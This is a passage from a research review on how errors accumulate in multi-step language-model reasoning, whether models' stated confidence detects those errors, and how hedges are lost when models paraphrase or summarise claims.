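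When mistakes cluster, the same number of them leaves more runs free of mistakes. With the two software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If mistakes at that rate were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average length in the software tasks, would have a 25% chance of containing none. With clustering, the chance is 0.97 to the power 28, or 43%. But someone who has just found a mistake should be much more suspicious of the next few steps.

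Rahman and colleagues also used language models to sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two such models agreed only moderately on how to sort the mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, a difference Rahman and colleagues attribute to feedback from the environment. Noticing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering from it. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases when relying only on their own reasoning, but a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but had no comparable way to check whether a fix had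 worked.

### A few steps carry most of the risk

The constant-error model also assumes that every step is equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose two error rates instead. In a text of n tokens, k are key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge. They might state a fact, say, or refer back to something much earlier. The rest follow from grammar and the words nearby. The probability that everything is correct is then:

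P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and non-key tokens, and e_non shrinks towards zero as context builds up. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate from several earlier studies that 5–10% of tokens are key. If each token in a 1,000-token text has a 1% chance of being wrong, the text will be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk and the others carry none, it will be free of errors 40% of the time.

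How reliability changes with length n depends on how k grows. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n. If k grows with the square root of n, reliability falls faster, but still more slowly than in the constant-error model. If k stops growing once the text has established the main facts, extra length does not lower reliability.

The evidence mostly concerns the share of key tokens, which is a weakness because a fixed share would make k grow in proportion to n, and reliability would still fall exponentially. With 10,000 tokens, 900 of them key, the example above gives one error-free text in about 8,500. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula on one benchmark, and that they argued for their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

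A puzzle experiment provides direct evidence that some steps are riskier than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, taking (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. On most moves the models almost never erred, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. The hard moves differed from one model to another.

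Averaging over such steps hides the problem, and so does voting. If a model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time, a majority of 101 votes will be right only about 2% of the time. Voting works on the Tower of Hanoi, another puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé used, because the error rate is low on every move.

Their results also show a drawback of giving a model only the current position. The model can't imitate its earlier mistakes, but it also can't detect or correct them. Pushkin and Abbé had the models plan eight moves ahead when their first answers disagreed, and combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles of 195 moves, whereas isolated moves failed beyond 143. For GPT-5.2, a correct first move made the rest of a plan much more reliable, so a model's own history can also help it.

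### Recovery from inserted errors

Observing natural mistakes can't show what a given mistake does to the rest of a chain, so several researchers have inserted errors deliberately. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school word problems and asked them to finish. In one condition, the partial solution contained a calculation error. One gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini correctly halved 54 and answered 27.

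A single false equation cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. Some models identified the error and corrected it. In one case, Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution, then recalculated without identifying the error.

Changing the units, such as from minutes to seconds, hurt performance less on average, but it lowered GPT-5.2's score by eight points, slightly more than the false equation did. Models often carried the new unit through to the answer without comment. Some of those answers perhaps should not count as wrong, because many of the questions do not specify the unit for the answer, as Aravindan and Kejriwal point out.

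Each problem in that study had a short solution, and somebody else had written the start of it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through their own chains of thought. They cut a successful chain at one of five points, changed or added a step, and had the same model continue from there eight times. The changes included a wrong reasoning step, a made-up mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

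Most models nearly always reached the right answer in a majority of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

Recovery made the chains longer. The table gives the average change in length, in percent, for six of the models.

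| Model | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated reasoning | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +32 | +66 | +146 | +665 | −37 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +10 | +15 | +22 | +54 | −62 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +18 | +21 | +74 | +158 | +238 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +9 | +11 | +61 | +53 | −22 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +390 | +392 | +441 | +625 | +331 |
| QwQ-32B | +16 | +18 | +35 | +167 | −44 |

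Most models wrote little extra text to repair a wrong step but much more after irrelevant text. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much after almost any interruption, including a correct step written by another model.

For the last column, another model reworded the whole chain up to the cut while keeping the same content. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the inserted errors. von Recum and colleagues think the reason is that the rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in untouched chains, compared with 7% in the reworded text. The share stayed near 8% when the original model took over again. After the other changes, doubt rose sharply and returned to normal within about five sentences.

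The rewriting also changed the style in other ways, so the missing doubt may not be the whole explanation. Von Recum and colleagues tested doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each change in a set of logic problems. Adding it after the start of an unrelated chain of thought, early on, raised the share of problems solved by 20 percentage points. Adding it after a wrong step raised the share by about one point, although there was little room for improvement.

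All of these recoveries happened under favourable conditions. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and the reasoning was sound up to the point where the error was inserted. The inserted error often contradicted something just above it, whereas a model's own mistake may come from a misunderstanding that also affects its attempts to check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting without outside help. If that is right, high recovery rates from inserted slips are weak evidence of how well the best models correct the errors they still make.

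### Failed attempts left in view

Reasoning models can do much worse when the context contains a complete wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose difficult problems that models solved only some of the time. They showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new answer. Accuracy was often 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models started fresh. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost zero to about six points across the competition sets.

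This qualifies the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning. In the running-sum task, a model could ignore its old totals and work from the list, but here it had to find an approach to a hard problem, and the failed draft supplied one. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than attempts made without it.

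Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues separately examined the attempts in which a model had itself concluded that the draft was wrong. In these, some models did as well as with a fresh start, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level because the reasoning it had rejected still influenced its answer. When it repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved.

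### Keeping results and retrying the rest

A system can also check each intermediate result, keep those that pass, and retry those that fail. This saves work, because a mistake in step 80 doesn't force it to repeat the first 79. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out in October 2026 when such a system is reliable. It works as follows:

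1. Generate a candidate for the next step from the results kept so far.
2. Check it. If it passes, keep it and move on.
3. If it fails, try again, up to R times in all. If every attempt fails, stop.

The system can fail by running out of attempts or by accepting a wrong result, and allowing more attempts reduces only the first kind of failure. Suppose each attempt has a 58% chance of producing a correct result that passes, a 2% chance of producing a wrong result that passes, and a 40% chance of being rejected. With one attempt, the system ends without an accepted result 40% of the time, and with five, only 1% of the time. But of the results that pass, 0.02 / 0.60 = 3.3% are wrong, whether they passed on the first attempt or the fifth. The system should therefore record this 3.3% chance of error with each accepted result, rather than only that the result passed.

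Let α be the highest share of accepted results that are wrong at any step, given that everything kept before is correct, and let ρ be the highest chance of a rejection. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of completing N steps with every kept result correct is at least:

[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

This is the constant-error formula again, but without the assumption of independence. Each factor is a lower limit on the chance of getting a step right after a correct start, and the chain rule allows multiplying those. To guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ with a limited number of attempts, the system needs:

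α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For a 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right, no more than about one in 1,950 accepted results can be wrong. In the example, 3.3% of the results the check accepts are wrong, so the chance of getting through 100 steps correctly would be about 3%, however many retries the system allows. A stricter check can lower α, but it may also reject more correct results or take more computation.

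The threshold is a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that a wrong result, once kept, is never corrected. A system that sometimes repairs earlier results, as some of the software agents did when a test failed, may reach 95% with a less accurate check.

Liu and colleagues did not test this guarantee in their experiments. They paired 500 mathematics problems and measured how often models solved the second of each pair. Across four DeepSeek models, the success rate was 36.2% when the prompt included nothing from the first problem, 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. But the second problem never depended on the first answer, and the prompts also differed in their instructions, so the gain doesn't measure how much a wrong intermediate result would harm a later step that needs it.

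## Whether models' stated confidence registers errors and accumulates doubt

A model could carry doubt forward by stating, after every step, the probability that the step is correct (its step confidence) and the probability that every step so far is correct (its trajectory confidence). A low step confidence would mark a weak step, and the trajectory confidence would reflect the doubt accumulated so far. In October 2026, Theron tested whether these stated confidences register errors, whether they accumulate doubt, and whether a low one changes what a model does next.

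### Finding the first wrong step

Theron used four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). Their developers trained them to follow instructions, not to reason at length. Each model attempted 400 or 550 maths problems eight times each, for 15,200 attempts in all. The problems came from GSM8K and from the middle levels of MATH-500, a harder set based on competition mathematics. The model had to write both figures after each step.

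The analysis kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so every error occurred on a problem the model could solve. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then looked for the first wrong step in each of the 3,873 remaining attempts. It saw the reference solution but not the confidence figures, and it had instructions to ignore steps that followed correctly from an earlier wrong result. The 2,017 steps it marked are therefore native errors. Only 66 of them came from Phi-4, because it solved most of the problems in more than 85% of its attempts.

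Theron first tested the judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the first error. In 100 faulty solutions, the judge chose the exact step 85 times and came within one step 94 times. It also passed 97 of the 100 solutions without errors. Theron then checked 30 of the experiment's own attempts by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 28. The judge probably marked some of the 2,017 errors one step too early or too late. But this can't be hiding a drop in confidence, because average confidence was just as flat one step before and one step after the marked step.

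### Confidence at the moment of error

Qwen's trajectory confidence averaged 95.1% at the first error, compared with 95.5% in attempts without errors. The corresponding averages were 97.2% and 99.3% for Llama, 99.2% and 99.8% for Mistral, and 99.9% and 100% for Phi-4. Qwen's trajectory confidence rose by an average of half a point at the step that contained the error.

Trajectory confidence responded to errors most often in Llama, where it fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors, compared with 4.1% of the matching steps in error-free attempts at the same problems. In the other three models, fewer than 2% of errors came with such a drop.

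Between 36% and 60% of the attempts in the analysis were free of errors, depending on the model, so a trajectory confidence near 100% was far too high. The analysis exaggerates this overconfidence because it left out easy problems, where such confidence may have been justified.

Overconfident figures can still be useful if they rank steps well. To measure ranking, Theron labelled the first wrong step and everything after it as off track, since from that point on the steps so far are not all correct.

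With these labels, a step's position alone predicts whether it is off track. Suppose one four-step attempt is correct throughout and another is wrong from step 3 onward. Treating later steps as more suspect ranks 10 of the 12 pairs of wrong and correct steps correctly (counting ties as half), for an AUROC of 0.83. But the step number doesn't show which attempt went wrong. In Theron's data, step number alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74.

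Theron therefore compared only steps at the same position, such as third steps with third steps. In these comparisons, the AUROC of trajectory confidence was 0.537 for Qwen, 0.561 for Llama, 0.525 for Mistral and 0.500 for Phi-4, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Leaving out the 231 attempts that reached the right answer despite an error made no real difference.

Without this control, the four models' AUROCs were 0.508, 0.600, 0.526 and 0.502, all below what the step number achieves by itself. A model that lowered its trajectory confidence a little at each step because risk adds up would have scored about 0.7, even if it never noticed a mistake.

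Other measures of confidence have similar problems with length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that answer length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) finds that filters based on token probabilities largely detect chain length. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number in runs of up to 50 steps by agents built on four models.

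### Step confidences that do not multiply

At the first error, Qwen's step confidence averaged 95.3% and its trajectory confidence 95.1%, as if the earlier steps carried no risk. By the chain rule, its trajectory confidence should have equalled the product of its step confidences, which was 9.2 points lower. Three steps at 95% each would produce roughly the same gap, since 0.95³ is about 0.86.

The gap was only 1.7 points in Llama, 0.7 in Phi-4 and 0.6 in Mistral, but when step confidences are this close to 100%, a model can produce a small gap without multiplying them. If it writes 99.8% after each of four steps, the product is 99.2%, so repeating 99.8% as its trajectory confidence misses by only 0.6 points. The small gaps therefore aren't evidence that these three models accumulated doubt better than Qwen, though only Qwen's figures clearly show a failure to multiply.

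Even Qwen's result depends on how one reads the question. The chain rule needs the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, but Theron's prompt asked about each step "taken on its own". Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show why the difference matters. Suppose both steps of a two-step chain succeed if the same fair coin lands heads and fail otherwise. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the chain succeeds half the time. If instead one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, 0.5 is still calibrated for each step, but the chain never succeeds.

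For two steps that each have probability p of being correct, with a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

P(both correct) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.95, this is 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ, so repeating 95% as the trajectory confidence is right only if ρ is 1, meaning the two steps always succeed or fail together. Real errors tend to occur together. In ALFWorld, where agents do simulated household chores through text commands, Lin and colleagues found that longer runs stayed free of errors more often than the product of the steps' success rates implied. The product may therefore be somewhat too strict a standard for Qwen, but Qwen's trajectory confidence would be coherent only if its mistakes coincided almost perfectly. A later experiment could avoid the ambiguity about correlation by asking how likely each step is to be correct if the earlier ones are.

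### The confidence ratchet

Theron also tested an idea called the confidence ratchet. A model might register doubt at an error but then regain its confidence unusually fast, with the error still uncorrected, because the next steps treat the faulty one as sound.

For every drop of at least ten points in trajectory confidence, except drops at the final step, the test measured how much of the drop the next step reversed. If confidence falls from 98% to 80% and then returns to 95%, the next step has reversed 15 of the 18 points, or 83%. A ratchet would make this share larger after errors than after drops in error-free attempts.

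The share was about 7 percentage points smaller after errors (53 drops) than in error-free attempts (64 drops), with a 95% confidence interval from 26 points smaller to 12 points larger. This rules out a strong ratchet but not a weak one. The result comes mostly from Llama, which supplied 88 of the 117 drops. The other models expressed hardly any doubt that could later fade.

Confidence tended to return after both kinds of drop. A rise in trajectory confidence is incoherent, even in an attempt with no errors, unless the next step brings in new evidence, for instance by checking an earlier result.

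### What an inserted doubt does

To test whether models would respond to lower stated confidence, Theron cut off faulty attempts just after the first wrong step and replaced both confidence figures with 95%, 50% or 10%. Each model then continued from that point eight times. Theron did the same with error-free attempts cut off at similar depths, using only the 95% and 10% figures. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

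| Model | After a wrong step, 95% tag | After a wrong step, 10% tag | After a correct step, 95% tag | After a correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The 10% tag raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points, although it didn't identify the error. Phi-4's large gain comes from only 25 faulty attempts, so its size is uncertain. In Qwen, Mistral and Phi-4, a 50% tag worked almost as well as a 10% tag. Only Llama clearly responded to the degree of doubt.

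In a second version, the prompt also told the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever trajectory confidence was below 50%. With a 10% tag, Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 then corrected 33% to 39% of the errors, about as many as when Theron told them outright that the step seemed to contain an error. Mistral corrected only 9%, so it may lack the skill to repair its mistakes.

The same tag did harm when the step was correct, lowering Llama's success on sound attempts by 22.8 points when combined with the extra instruction. It also triggered about as much rethinking after correct steps as after wrong ones. In both cases, words such as "wait" and "recalculate" appeared in 92% of Llama's continuations and 84% of Phi-4's. So a written doubt makes these models recheck a step almost regardless of whether it contains an error.

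### How often a monitor must be right

Since the models did not flag their own errors, Theron considered adding a separate monitor that writes a 10% tag after suspicious steps. Such a monitor helps when it flags a real error and does harm when it flags a sound step. Let q be its precision, the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. Let G be the gain in accuracy from flagging a wrong step and L the loss from flagging a correct one. The average change per flag is:

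q × G − (1 − q) × L

This is positive only if:

q > L / (G + L)

For Llama without the extra instruction, G is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and L is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / 23.2 = 56%. Over 100 flags, the monitor produces a net gain of about three right answers if 70 flags point to real errors, and a net loss of about four if only 40 do. The break-even precision is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

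The precision of a monitor's flags depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If one step in ten is wrong, 64% of its flags are right, which is enough to help Llama. If 3% of steps are wrong, only 33% of its flags are right, and using it makes Llama worse. Drops in Llama's own confidence would be a less precise signal. They occurred at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of matching correct steps, so even if one step in ten were wrong, only about 19% of flags based on them would be right.

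These thresholds are probably too lenient, because they compare a 10% tag with a 95% tag. A real system would leave unflagged steps alone, and Llama already corrected 13.4% of its errors when its own figures were left in place. Using this baseline reduces G to 7.4 points and, if L stays the same, raises the break-even precision to 64%. False alarms also add up over a chain. Theron calculates that at a rate of 5% per step, about 23% of attempts will have had at least one false alarm before the sixth step.

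### How far these results reach

All four models are small by current standards, and none was trained to check and revise its work. The problems were also all mathematical, so someone could catch a miscalculation by redoing the sum. The weak evidence in the delivery example is different, because rereading the one news report can't settle whether the plant is closed. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep track of a premise it had already identified as doubtful.

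The models also had to give their confidence figures in a fixed format, and they wrote them in the same pass as the reasoning. Theron did not test whether a model could find its errors when shown its own attempt afresh. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives a reason to expect that this would produce different results. If a model always picks the most probable answer, the same probabilities give it no basis for doubting that answer, but a separate evaluation can disagree with it.

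The format in which models report confidence may also hide information about errors that is present in their activations. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong results in short chains of arithmetic and tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them also in thinking mode. When they required a confidence score, the scores collapsed to two values with indistinguishable error rates, even though a simple classifier could detect the planted errors from the models' activations.

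### Reasoning models and their final answers

The main evidence that reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with counterparts that do not reason at length. For Qwen3, the counterpart was the same model with thinking mode off. Each model answered a question and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying error, which puts a few comparisons in doubt but not the overall pattern.

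One measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. On a set of trivia questions, the ECE was 0.084 for GLM-4 and 0.029 for its reasoning version, GLM-Z1. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, rose from 0.675 to 0.777. On another set, GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than GLM-4 but still had better calibration and ranking, so better confidence was not just a by-product of better answers.

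Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at regular points in their chains of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration generally improved over the course of the chain in the reasoning models, but not in the non-reasoning models. The researchers then edited one model's chains. Removing the passages where the model explored alternatives or backtracked raised its expected calibration error (ECE) on the trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no chain. Removing the passage where it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063.

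This result is compatible with Theron's because the two studies asked about different things. Yoon and colleagues asked for a model's confidence in one final answer after it had considered the alternatives, while Theron asked models without reasoning training about each step as they wrote it. Trying to refute a final answer can provide a lot of information about that answer without revealing which intermediate conclusion is weak.

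Studies mostly find that models' stated confidence is better after solving a problem than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this, with the largest gains in mathematics. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) often finds it too in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On logic problems, however, Sonnet's confidence was less accurate after solving (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). This exception matters here because logic problems are the kind of task that depends most on chained steps.

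*CALIBER* (2026) points out that the two figures measure different things. Before solving, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve such a question, while afterwards it can judge a particular answer. An improvement between the two therefore shows that attempting a problem is informative, but it does not show that the model's confidence in its answer reflects its doubt about each step.

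### Whether longer thinking makes models overconfident

Reasoning training and extra reasoning time can affect calibration differently. When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their chains of thought, calibration did not reliably improve.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that longer thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. They tested the model on statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, in which scientists mark findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess each statement's label, and with larger thinking budgets it increasingly chose labels that were too high. The researchers found a similar effect with expert ratings of how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer.

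This test measures whether a model can identify how well supported experts consider a claim, not whether it can detect its own errors. It is therefore a poor comparison with Yoon and colleagues' work, but it is close to the question of support. Without sources, a model that reasons for longer can draw only on its own memory, so it adds arguments without adding evidence. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' label 88% of the time, compared with at most 45% without it. The search may have found the labels in the published reports, so the size of that gain is weak evidence that the model judges support better.

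*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026), a smaller study, makes the broader claim that longer reasoning can induce overconfidence, but its evidence is weaker. In its data for Llama-3.1-8B, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 percentage points without reasoning, but by only about 25 with the most reasoning. The study used 47 questions, and only 42% of the responses were usable. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The expected calibration error is given as 0.015 where the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.245, but this error can't be smaller than the gap.

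Instead of asking a model to state its confidence, many systems use the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Reasoning harms this measure more consistently than it harms stated confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. When the models reasoned first, they usually gave more correct answers, but their token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The ranking worsened even more in a reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

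In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but as the reasoning moved towards 3, the probability of answering 3 rose above what it had been without any reasoning. By the end of a chain, the text has usually settled on an answer, and the model mostly just copies it. The token probability then measures how likely the answer is given the chain and leaves out the chance that the chain is wrong, which is how the delivery forecast came out at 0.9.

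Longer chains did not cause the problem, since they were associated with lower probabilities on average. Sampling ten complete answers and counting how many agreed was the remedy that worked. Each sample goes through the uncertain steps again, so doubt about an early step can show up as disagreement among the final answers, unless the model makes the same mistake every time. Asking the models whether their answer was correct gave mixed results.

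### Expressions of doubt along the way

Reasoning models write phrases such as "maybe" and "let me check" far more often than other models do. If these phrases marked weak steps, a reader could use them to track a model's doubt without asking for numerical confidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training for reasoning increases admissions of uncertainty. These admissions often did not predict whether the answer was correct, but sometimes they were associated with wrong answers. That association could serve as a warning sign, but a reader can't rely on it if it appears only in some models and tasks.

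*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisive the wording of each step was, from 0 to 1. For QwQ-32B, accuracy fell from 87% on competition mathematics to 11% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, while average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. The wording became more tentative on harder questions, but by much less than the drop in accuracy justified.

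They mainly compared how confident the model's wording sounded with its internal confidence, which they estimated from token probabilities, from internal states, and from how often the model wrote a consistent step when it tried again. Reasoning training by itself did not bring the wording closer to these estimates. But the estimates disagreed, averaging 0.61, 0.82 and 0.70 for QwQ on Humanity's Last Exam, so whether a step sounds too sure depends on which estimate is used.

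### Confidence during long research tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had research agents state their confidence at every step, as Theron did, but with much larger models and longer tasks. They tested five models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and access to web search, on three sets of difficult questions. At the last step, stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was only 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

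The agents were overconfident throughout. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. Lin and colleagues found in their own agent runs that averages over all stages can hide overconfidence that appears only late, so it matters to look at each stage separately.

These agents may have noticed weak conclusions despite the poor figures at the halfway point, because Li and colleagues compared confidence with the final result, and the agents often changed direction. On the hardest web searches, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of plan, with an average of 8.5. If an agent rightly doubts a lead, drops it and succeeds with another, its earlier low confidence counts as a false alarm.

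Early confidence should predict the outcome better in tasks where earlier actions are harder to abandon. Li and colleagues found this with three of the models on command-line tasks, where each command can change files that later commands depend on. Confidence halfway through these tasks predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents also changed direction less often on these tasks than on the web searches, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

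For research tasks, acting on the agent's final confidence worked better than acting on its confidence along the way. Li and colleagues compared two systems. One made the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%, while the other let it finish and restarted the whole task if its final confidence was below 90%. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps with both models they tried. But a restart discards sound intermediate conclusions along with faulty ones, because a single confidence figure at the end doesn't show which conclusions caused the doubt.

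## How hedges are lost when conclusions are restated or handed on

Long tasks produce more text than a model can keep in its context, and they often involve several models. Agents therefore write summaries and notes for later use, send queries to tools, and pass messages to one another. Each of these is a handoff, in which a later step relies on an intermediate result without seeing all the work behind it. In the delivery example, "one report suggests the plant is closed, perhaps 80%" might become "supplier's plant closed" in a note. A model that reads only the note can't tell that the claim was uncertain, so it can't take that into account.

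### Rewriting a sentence changes how certain it sounds

The simplest way to study this loss is to have a model reword a single sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines certainty distortion as the share of rewritten texts that sound more or less certain than the original. In one example, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind the breastbone was possibly due to chronic lung disease, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

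The study used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a phrase such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased both sets, and also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. A sixth model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts were opposite.

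The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the level of certainty.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
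| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama showed no tendency in either direction on the scientific findings and tended to lower certainty on radiology. GPT-5.4-nano also showed no clear tendency on the findings. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news. News stories written by people about the same findings differed in certainty in 24% of cases, although the journalists may have had other information and aims.

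These rates depend on a judgment that people find hard. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings correlated better with the average human rating than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34), so the judge is a reasonable substitute for one more human rater. But many of the shifts it counted would probably go unnoticed by some readers.

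Belem and colleagues also had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, up to five times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain barely changed. The total would have reached 67% if each paraphrase had made a fifth of the remaining sentences sound more certain, so some sentences seem less susceptible than others. On the scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase.

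The models rewrote other people's sentences rather than reasoning from their own conclusions. Within one chain of thought, the original hedge usually remains in the context, where a later step can still use it, so the results apply most directly to notes, summaries and messages that replace the original text.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrased findings and from 64% to 42% for news. Among the remaining distortions, increases and decreases were about equally common. This balance helps someone who averages over many claims, but a chain of reasoning may depend on a single claim.

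### Summaries and agent memory

Summaries can also drop the limits on a claim, such as which patients a study covered. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated results too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the ten overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

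The wording of a hedge may affect whether it is kept when text is shortened. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, compression removed conversational hedges more than formal ones. Reasoning models express much of their doubt conversationally, so their notes could lose hedges in the same way, though the study did not test this.

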